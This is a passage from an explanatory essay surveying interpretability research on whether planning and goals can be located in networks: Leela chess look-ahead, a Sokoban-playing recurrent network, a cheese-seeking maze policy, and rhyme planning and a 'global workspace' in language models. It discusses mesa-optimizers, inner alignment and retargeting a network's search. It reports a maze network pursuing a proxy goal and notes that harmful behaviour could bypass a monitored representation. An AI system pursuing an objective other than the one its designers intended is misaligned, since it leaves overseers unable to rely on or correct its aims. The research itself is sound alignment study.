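A middle layer might also favour the right move by luck. In the example with the queen, layer 3 already ranked the winning move first, but that move is a capture with check, which simple heuristics might suggest. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

The results resembled those on solved puzzles. The third move's target square mattered most in the middle to late layers, and the first move's square mattered more after layer 11. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Classifiers predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

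The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

In a stricter test of whether look-ahead was responsible for the right move, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still the favourite in the next-to-last layer. Cutting the entry in L12H12 displaced the right move in 29.9% of them. Cutting all the head's other entries did so in 9.8%, probably because the right move was often only slightly ahead.

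Also cutting the matching entry in L13H3, a head in the next layer, raised the figure to 44.4%. So L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. It might carry the same information all along, or it might contribute more when L12H12 fails, as in self-repair. Calculating the interaction between the two heads would also require the result of cutting L13H3 alone.

Information can also reach the first move's square by other paths, so these percentages are minimum estimates. They show that look-ahead supported the right move in a large minority of the tested puzzles. In the rest, heuristics may have been enough, or the information may have taken another path.

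### Where the network overrides the move

The override is easier to locate than the look-ahead. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the right move first after the last attention block. Only one feed-forward block remains, so in these puzzles the override must happen there. This block is not simply a fault to remove, because the last layer as a whole raises the network's rating by about 600 points and so must improve many other moves.

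Forgotten puzzles also violate the assumption that removing parts never helps, because each is, by definition, a position where the network chooses the right move if a researcher switches off its later layers. The ratings in the table rise with every layer kept, so the assumption can seem to hold on average yet fail in thousands of positions. In those positions, finding one necessary set doesn't rule out a complete planner elsewhere.

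Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change scores for features such as each king's safety, using formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8. Early and middle layers leaned towards attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

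They then tried to reverse this preference by shifting the activations at layer 13 in a direction that makes the network less inclined to choose moves that reduce the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

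This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the override. It is weaker evidence that the shift only uncovers a result the network has already computed, because the shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that Leela had not solved at any layer. Most of the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles are checks or captures, so a general push towards aggressive play would produce some of them without look-ahead. The shift also doesn't show where the preference is, because steering improved results at every layer for three of the four features tested.

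The training objective does not seem to cause the forgetting. Leela is trained to match its move probabilities to how often an external search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. The preference for safety probably comes from more ordinary positions, in which giving up a queen is usually a mistake.

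Leela's second output, which estimates the result of the game, also suggests that not every part of the network represents the position as winning. In the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. The estimate rose to 75.6% once the researchers made the right move. This output reads from the last layer, so the override may affect it too.

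Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes. But they tested the causes in only one network, so it is unclear whether the others lose the right move in the same way.

### What a move can reveal about look-ahead

In the forgotten puzzles, a knockout can damage the look-ahead without changing whether Leela plays the right move. Leela plays a wrong move before the knockout and usually still plays a wrong one afterwards, so a researcher who looked only at its moves would usually miss the damage. In one forgotten puzzle with a checkmate in two, cutting the L12H12 entry reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, which would not have changed a count of solved puzzles. The log odds fell by 1.79, nearly as much as from patching the third move's square in solved puzzles.

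A wrong move after a knockout is also weak evidence that look-ahead is absent or broken, because the knockout may only have made the last layers favour a safer move. Checking which move the network favours at each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did, would show whether it still finds the right one.

Correct moves can also be misleading, because Leela might lose its look-ahead and still play the winning move if a heuristic favours the same capture or check. To reduce this risk, Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that a weaker network could solve, but this doesn't eliminate it.

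An engineer could not confirm that a network had stopped planning just by watching its moves, because look-ahead that has no visible effect in one setting could decide the move in another. In Leela, a modest shift in the activations of one layer brought back most of the forgotten moves.

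## Is planning localized in a Sokoban network?

Researchers know where Leela holds information about future moves, but not how it computes those moves. They know more about a smaller network that plays Sokoban, because they have traced many steps of its planning to particular weights. Researchers can therefore compare knockout results with a fairly detailed account of how the network plans.

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time around a grid of walls and floor, and pushes boxes onto targets by walking into them. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels in these studies have four boxes in an area of 8 × 8 squares.

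*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the type of network that later studies analyzed. The main version, DRC(3,3), is named for its three recurrent layers and the three passes it makes through them before each move. Its 96 channels also serve as its memory, because their activations carry over from one move to the next. Small grids of weights called kernels update each square from its own values and those of its eight neighbours, so information mostly spreads one square at a time.

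The network learned Sokoban by trial and error, from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for each step. The researchers did not give it the rules or a search program.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One test was whether a network plays better with more time, as a planner should. They made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC networks' success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

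In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar effect. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

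The network also gives itself more time to compute. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the research organization FAR.AI's account of this work, describes a level that the network makes unsolvable if it moves immediately but solves if it waits.

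This is better evidence of planning than good play alone, because a fixed table of responses would not improve by waiting. But it doesn't show what the network does with the time, since heuristics that correct a rough first guess over several rounds would also improve with extra time.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses simple classifiers, trained on the activations of another DRC(3,3), to find out what changes inside the network. For each square, one classifier predicts whether the agent will step there again, and from which direction. The other predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and which way. Together, the predictions map the routes that the network is about to take.

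The classifiers worked about equally well in all three layers, and much better than classifiers that saw only the level. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so each square seems to hold its own part of the plan. The predictions improved while the network made no moves. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time only once the classifiers could read its plans reasonably well.

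Bush and colleagues then rewrote the plans. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, either for the agent or for a box. The network normally takes the short route. In one layer at a time, they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the network solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with adding random patterns of similar size:

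| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The difference is still large enough in most rows to conclude that the network uses these plans to choose its moves.

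The table does not show that the plan is in any one layer. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and the third passes them back to the first, so a change in any layer can spread to the others. For boxes, the advantage over random patterns was 76.5 points in the third layer and 24.7 in the first. Box plans may matter more in the third layer, or the network may have less opportunity to correct a change there before moving.

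Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested similar changes on hard standard levels. Editing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came from edits that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

The network usually went back to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing. This resembles self-repair in language models, but the same planner could be responsible, since the network receives the level again before every move and can recompute the route. Recovery after a brief intervention is therefore weak evidence that a recurrent network has a second planner.

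### How the network builds a plan

A classifier can combine small amounts of information from many channels. In *Path Channels*, their later study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that many single channels already represent moves in a particular direction. Some use strongly positive values and others strongly negative ones. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand:

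| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

They call the first three groups, 59 channels in total, path channels. By examining the kernels that connect them, the researchers worked out how a plan develops:

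1. Kernels that read the picture of the level find the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Plan-extension kernels carry this activation to the next square along. They extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until the two ends meet. Other kernels make turns by activating a channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
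3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels also carry these values back along the path, which weakens a blocked route and lets another one grow.
4. If channels for two directions are active on the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins. This winner-takes-all competition affects only the short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps. Long-term channels hold moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.
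5. The path of each box passes to the agent's channels, shifted so that the agent will stand behind the box. The next-move channels, all in the third layer, then extract the next step.

The researchers tested the third step in a level where a path working backwards from the target ran into a wall. Normally the path weakened and the network found another route. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across suitable cases from 512 levels, this change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as the competition between directions.

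To test the competition between routes, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

This knockout is unusually informative because it removes the connections that should carry out one step of the procedure but leaves the channels in place. The network then fails in the specific way the explanation predicts. But the evidence comes from one specially built level, so it is unclear how often the network would fail ordinary levels without these kernels.

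### Knocking out the stored plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also used knockouts to check whether they had sorted the channels correctly. They set the stored values of a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the level and the remaining activations. This deletes the information the channels carried over from earlier moves, but they can still help compute the current one.

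The researchers measured the drop in the success rate on medium levels:

| Channels that lost their memory | Drop in success rate | Drop per channel |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 0.98 |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | 1.12 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | 0.28 |

(It is unclear whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the original success rate, but this doesn't affect how they compare.)

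Damage grew with the number of path channels removed, as in Lashley's mass action, but it also depended heavily on the kind of channel. Removing the memory of 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as removing the memory of 37 other channels.

The first and second rows can also be used to estimate how much damage the remaining 22 path channels added:

first 37 channels: 41.3 / 37 = 1.12 per channel

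remaining 22 channels: (57.6 − 41.3) / 22 = 0.74 per channel

Removing each of the last 22 channels added about a third less damage than removing each of the first 37. This looks more like a chain than a set of interchangeable copies. If removing the first 37 channels has already ruined the plan for a level, removing the rest can't add to the damage. With interchangeable copies, most of the damage would come from removing the last ones.

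Another possible explanation for the bend in the curve is that some medium levels need little memory between moves, so fewer levels are left for the network to fail as more channels are removed. The bend is also modest. If all 59 channels had mattered as much as the first 37 did on average, removing them would have caused a drop of 65.9%, about 8 points more than the actual drop, and the margins of error are a few points each. Nobody tested the remaining 22 channels alone. The path channels could also include both copies and chains, whose effects would partly cancel out in the average.

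The first and last rows come close to testing sufficiency. Removing the memory of the 37 other channels leaves only the path channels with a memory, and the network still performs fairly well. The path channels are therefore nearly sufficient for carrying information from one move to the next. It is harder to say whether they are necessary, because that depends on how well the network would play with no memory at all.

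None of these knockouts shows how well the network would play without planning. The network makes three passes through its layers before each move, and even without its stored plan, it can use those passes to build part of a new plan. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden state, the part of the memory that holds the path channels, with average values in every layer at the start of each move. The network then solved no levels. But this probably disrupted much more than planning, so the result doesn't separate the effect of losing planning from the effect of the other damage.

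### Where is the planner?

The path channels are an identifiable kind of component, and the network's plan can be read directly from them. But they make up 61% of the channels and are spread almost evenly across the three layers, with 19 in the first and 20 in each of the other two, so they are not a small module.

Having several channels for the same direction is useful partly because each kernel can extend a path by only one square. With these channels in several layers, the path can grow several squares before the next move. Other channels for the same direction differ in how far ahead they plan. The channels overlap in what they represent but have different functions, which is closer to degeneracy than to redundancy.

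The path channels hold the plan but not the whole planning procedure. The rules for extending a route, erasing it or choosing between two routes are in the kernels that connect the channels. Knocking out a channel removes the input those kernels work on, so researchers can't use a channel knockout to distinguish the stored plan from the process that produces it.

The procedure is still compact in the sense that a fairly small set of rules can plan a route anywhere in the level, because the network applies the same kernels to every square on every pass. But the rules are less tidy than the five steps. The clear patterns appear when the researchers average over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels they show for one type of extension differ from the ideal pattern.

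An experiment with larger levels also suggests that the procedure is difficult to isolate. The original network fails on some large levels because the activation of a path fades before the path reaches its destination. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of all the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2. The network could then solve one type of level on grids up to 40 × 40, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well. This could mean that other channels help to maintain a plan, or that the network works badly when only some of its signals become stronger.

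The network's moves are also easier to control at its output stage than in the planner. Editing one kind of next-move channel made the agent take a different action 99.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. But the next-move channels only pass on a decision that the path channels have mostly settled. Someone looking for the planner by finding the most effective place to steer the network would therefore choose the output stage, much as Hase and colleagues' results on editing facts would suggest.

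### Other networks

To check whether this arrangement was specific to one training run, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks that started from different random weights. They used an automatic method to find channels that predicted future moves very accurately. Each network had 28 to 36 such box and agent channels, which included both short-term and long-term plans. All four networks developed similar extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern clearly. The researchers did not repeat the channel knockouts, so the replication supports their account of the structure more than it supports the exact effects of removing it.

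The 2024 study also looked at a ResNet, a convolutional network that keeps no memory between moves. A classifier that used all of the ResNet's layers predicted future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%. (F1 penalizes both missed moves and false predictions.) A classifier that used a single layer reached only 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

Hobbhahn and Peigné expect networks without recurrence to rely mainly on heuristics. The ResNet represents a long plan without recurrence, but these studies did not trace how its weights produce the plan, so it may still use a stack of heuristics. It also solved only 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC(3,3).

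### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. To be one, the network must both search among plans and represent an objective.

The evidence for search has become stronger since 2024. That year, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They could not find separate values for separate plans. How much extra time the network needed on a level also had little relation to how much work a standard search program needed on it. *Pacing Outside the Box* already called this type of network a mesa-optimizer in the same year.

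The later analysis of the kernels did find that, in the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both, gives each a strength and suppresses the weaker one. This fits the definition of search, at least for routes. But the competition is between directions on individual squares, and the researchers have not identified a step that compares complete solutions to a level. They also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch boxes.

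The case for a represented objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along possible routes, and the strongest activation determines which way a box goes. The activations therefore serve partly as a value function.

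However, the activations do not track a route's length. The researchers showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected to the target.

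The network has a separate output that estimates future reward. The training algorithm uses this output to evaluate how well the network is doing, but the network doesn't use it to choose moves. The researchers suspect that it mostly counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, it summarizes a plan the network has already made and is not the objective that guided the planning.

An objective would still count if it differed from the training reward, which favours short routes. The closest candidate is probably the set of weights that start paths at targets and connect them to boxes. These weights make the network try to put boxes on targets, but they are also the first step of its planning procedure. The network has no separate description of a goal that an engineer could read or replace. In 2024, the researchers found a pattern that predicted which target the network would fill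 next, but editing it had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases.

If this counts as an explicitly represented objective, the definition covers some very simple systems. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an account of earlier work at FAR.AI, describes a network that solves mazes by eliminating dead ends. It calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because the method can connect any two points, but adds that the range of possible goals is very narrow. The Sokoban network does considerably more. It builds alternative routes and chooses between them, so it is reasonable to call it a learned planner that performs a limited kind of search. Whether it is also a mesa-optimizer depends on whether the weights and activations that carry out the search can also explicitly represent an objective.

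## Do goals and plans have a location in maze-solving and language networks?

In the Sokoban network, the weights that start a route at a target are also the closest thing it has to a goal, so an engineer can't replace the goal without changing the planning. One proposal for controlling AI systems requires the two to be separate.

### Retargeting a search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggests that an engineer with good enough interpretability tools could set a network's aims directly:

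1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever it ought to aim for, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the general-purpose search process inside the network.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a mesa-optimizer's objective differs from the one its designers intended to train. Designers would still have to work out which target to choose, and Wentworth thinks a nearly right target could be disastrous in a superintelligent system.

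The proposal assumes that networks learn concepts that roughly match human ones (the natural abstraction hypothesis), so there is something for the first step to find. It also assumes that the network contains a search process whose target can be changed. NicholasKees and janus expect any general-purpose search to have a changeable target. Wentworth suggests that a network without such a search process might not be very dangerous.

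Several readers doubted that the target could be separated from the rest so easily. An efficient search relies on heuristics to choose which options to explore, and those heuristics may suit only one goal. One reader gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. An engineer could set its search to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, but its rules for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

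Wentworth replied that a network could have general methods for producing heuristics. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance between two points, which is a rough guide whatever the destination. He also expects a general search to call itself on smaller problems, so the engineer should change only the target of the outermost search and let it keep setting its own subgoals. The disagreement is about how much of a network's planning machinery depends on its goal. If most of it does, a network given a new target would have little ability to reach it.

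### A network that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested part of this idea before the detailed work on Sokoban. They studied a convolutional network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes, which sees a picture of the maze and moves one square at a time. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so a network that sought cheese and one that sought the top-right corner would have earned similar rewards. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar case with red doors.

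With the cheese elsewhere, the trained network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues found that it reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split. Three distances, including the number of steps from the split to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Straight-line distance doesn't affect the length of the walk, so this looks more like a heuristic than a comparison of routes.

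About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these channels and found eleven with high values near the cheese. They then replaced the values in these eleven with values from other mazes. When the other maze had the cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

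The difference is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location and that the network uses it. But the replacement also supplies a false location, so the 40% doesn't show how the network would behave if these channels carried no location.

A second measurement suggests that the channels also carry other information. Across all the open squares in 30 mazes, replacing the eleven channels changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26% on average when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. So most of the change was unrelated to the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues found this result weaker than they expected, and suggest that they may have picked channels that affect the network's moves more than most.

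They came closest to removing the goal by editing all 128 channels. They recorded the network's activations on a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it moved. The network became much less likely to head for the cheese, and often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. It could still navigate, but tended to go towards the top right instead. So an edit can weaken the network's pursuit of one goal while preserving its ability to navigate, the kind of separation retargeting requires.

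### How far the maze network can be redirected

Mini and colleagues also tried to redirect the network by setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese, although they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, took the direct path from the start to each square, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the moves along it:

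score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, a network with a score of 0.647 would make every move correctly only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), and one with a score of 0.695 only 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. The further a square was from the path to the top-right corner, the harder it was to send the network there.

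Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than any of these edits, so the researchers conclude that it must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find. They call its goal representations redundant and distributed because these other mechanisms and the eleven known channels all track the cheese. But there is limited evidence that the channels are interchangeable copies. Although one channel can redirect the network by itself, the researchers used only seven "effective" channels in some experiments, so the other four may have little effect.

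The channels also may not represent a goal. The cheese is visible in the picture, and the channels might only record where it is. Setting an activation in channel 55 would then be like showing the network cheese that isn't there, and the network would respond as it usually does to cheese. Wentworth wants to change what a network pursues, which is a bigger change than misleading it about where its current target is. Mini and colleagues also didn't work out how the network finds a route, so they had no search process to retarget. The later Sokoban studies came much closer to working this out by tracing the weights that extend and erase routes.

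### Planned rhymes

Researchers have mostly looked for plans in language models by studying rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation built from features that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept.

When the model reached the line break after the first line of a couplet, features for several possible rhyme words were already active. TWIML AI's introduction to an interview with one of the researchers, *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, gives the example of "rabbit", which the model selected before it composed the line. Lindsey and colleagues could change how the line ended by suppressing the features for a planned word at the line break and injecting those for another. The same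 intervention at other positions had no effect.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead. We would also expect search to have several candidates active at once, but a model could activate every common rhyme by association and use the most strongly activated one, without evaluating how well each would complete the line.

Suppressing or injecting a word tests the content of a plan, much as devaluing a rat's food changes what the rat is deciding about but leaves its brain intact. If a model that loses one rhyme prepares another, its planning machinery must still be working. Testing that machinery would require removing the components that produce candidate rhymes or choose between them. The model should then be unable to prepare a rhyme in advance for any couplet, though it might still rhyme by using the first line when it reaches the last word.

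### How far ahead do language models plan?

A model may represent the word it will end on early without this affecting the words it writes before it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore proposes a stricter definition of latent planning, which is planning in the activations rather than in written reasoning. Under this definition, the same representation must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models have features for the planned word that cause them to write "an", and ablating these features changes the output.

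Couplets gave weaker results by this standard. Models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering models towards a planned word produced some planning, and more in larger models.

Ma and Rui also found this contrast between Gemma-3-27B and other models when they patched all layers simultaneously at the line break. Gemma switched to the other couplet's rhyme in 67% of its completions. None of the other 13 models they tested, including one with 70 billion weights, did so in more than 7%.

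The other models that could rhyme reliably used the last word of the first line instead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) got a similar result by steering. According to Ma and Rui, it found that most open models of up to 30 billion weights have their "planning sites" at that word. The term may overstate the result, because a model has to get the rhyme from the last word. Changing its activations there would change the rhyme even if the model planned nothing and used that word only when it reached the end of the second line.

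In Gemma, the rhyme depends on the activations at the last word before the line break up to about layer 30, and on those at the line break after that. To measure the contribution of the five attention heads that attend from the line break to that word, Ma and Rui changed only the activations at the word, recorded how this altered the heads' output at the line break, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. The model switched rhymes 57% of the time, about 90% as often as when they replaced the whole state at the line break in the layer where that worked best. Patching random sets of heads or the feed-forward blocks they tested had no effect.

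The five heads therefore seem to be an unusually localized relay, as their attention pattern suggested. But the result comes from only five pairs of couplets, and the researchers only patched the heads; they didn't knock them out. Without these heads, Gemma might read the rhyme from the original word, as the other models do.

### Removing a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues came closer to removing machinery that language models use for many kinds of thinking. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they looked for activations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the residual stream affects the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix, J, which gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

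word scores = U × normalize(J × activation)

U is the matrix the model always uses to turn its final residual stream into scores. Each word then has its own direction in the activations. The further an activation points in that direction, the more it inclines the model to say the word, immediately or later. Typically about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can express. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

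Gurnee and colleagues found planned rhymes there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the direction for "fight" was active from the start of the second line. When they replaced it with the direction for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change also affected the word before the rhyme, so this couplet meets the stricter definition of planning, but it is a single example.

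They tested reasoning more thoroughly. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent the spider internally without naming it. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, replacements like this produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

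These exchanges change the content of the J-space. The researchers also knocked the content out. At every position, and in every layer of a chosen band, they removed the ten most active directions. They spared any word that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next words, so that they would not simply delete the answer. Removing the J-space from the widest band of layers had very different effects on different tasks:

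| Close to normal | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an unstated middle step |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating and summarizing |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Answering trivia and writing sonnets |

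Accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step. It fell much less on mathematics problems when the model could write out its working, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

By itself, this is a single dissociation, so the tasks on the right may just be harder. Most of the tasks on the left also require the model only to choose from a few answers or copy one, while those on the right mostly require it to produce its own wording. The J-space consists of directions that make the model likely to say particular words, and the knockout spared only the likely next words, so it could have deleted words that the model needed later in a summary or a sonnet. This explanation works less well for questions such as those about spiders, where the answer comes immediately.

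Another experiment deals better with the problem of difficulty because it used the same information in every task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for seven other passages. The model must therefore also hold the language of the text outside the J-space, in a form that only some of its processes use.

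Gurnee and colleagues checked whether reasoning could use such outside information too. They estimated the model's whole representation of an unstated concept, such as the spider, and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Over 90 prompts, swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, and swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time. When they held the concept's J-space activity at its normal values, swapping the outside part worked only 6% of the time, so most of that part's influence had passed through the J-space. This is better evidence than the knockout alone that reasoning depends exclusively on the J-space, at least for short factual questions.

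### Is any of this a located planner?

The experiments on these language models have not located a planner, meaning the components that generate candidate plans, evaluate them and choose among them. The rhyme features and the J-space hold the content of plans, and Gemma's five heads carry information that a plan needs.

The J-space is also an odd kind of location. It is more like a common format that many parts of the model use to exchange information than a component such as a head or a channel. It extends from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, and the knockout removes a different set of directions at each position and layer. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space.

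They did find components that pass its contents along. They selected the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that seemed best at copying J-space directions between positions. In one test, they added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. It reported the concept 54% of the time normally and 9% of the time with these heads removed. Removing random heads from the same layers didn't lower the rate. These heads are good candidates for a knockout during rhyme planning, but like Gemma's five, they may only move information that other parts produce.

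Multi-step reasoning also differs from planning. A model that works out "spider" and then "8" follows one chain of steps and need not compare alternatives. Even if some plans pass through the J-space, others may not. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

An engineer can already do a small part of what Wentworth proposed without finding a search process. Exchanging "fight" for "light" gives the model a different ending to write towards, and the rest of the network fits the line to it. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in simple questions, the model gave the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The method also has directions only for concepts that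 the model's vocabulary can name with a single token, so it has none for "what the user intends".

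## Could a collection of heuristics pass the same tests as a search algorithm?

If a language model's planned rhyme is changed from "fight" to "light", the model will write towards "light" whether a search or a set of learned rules picked "fight". Knockouts may also fail to distinguish a search from heuristics. Suppose that, in the chess puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and then checkmates with a rook from h4, Leela's choice depends on information stored at h4. A search that followed the line to its end would need this information, but so would a heuristic such as "give up the knight if capturing it would let a rook give check from h4". Removing the information would stop Leela from choosing the right move in both cases.

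The objection behind this example has three premises:

1. "Optimization" names a kind of algorithm, one that searches among candidates for those that score high on an objective.
2. Knockouts show only which outputs depend on which parts.
3. A search and a collection of heuristics can produce the same dependences.

If all three are true, no set of knockouts can show that a network contains an optimizer, let alone where it is.

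The first premise is the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but it assumes that we can tell search from other algorithms. The second premise is true of simple knockouts but too strong for interventions in general. For example, cutting the connections between two directions in the Sokoban network tested a specific prediction of one proposed algorithm, and each such test rules out some other algorithms. The objection therefore depends mostly on the third premise and on how many algorithms remain after demanding tests.

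### How different are search and heuristics?

Search in a trained network may look nothing like a textbook tree search. NicholasKees and janus describe search more generally as narrowing many candidates down to one. Choosing one of 2^N candidates takes N bits of optimization, so choosing one of 1,024 takes 10 bits. A network can gain many of these bits before comparing any candidates, by representing the problem in a compressed form that excludes most of the bad ones. Chess masters do something similar when they treat a common group of pawns as a single unit. People also search over constraints instead of solutions. For example, a chess player may first look for threats that every good plan has to deal with.

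If a researcher looks for candidate moves inside a network and finds none, the network might still be comparing threats, or comparing moves in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

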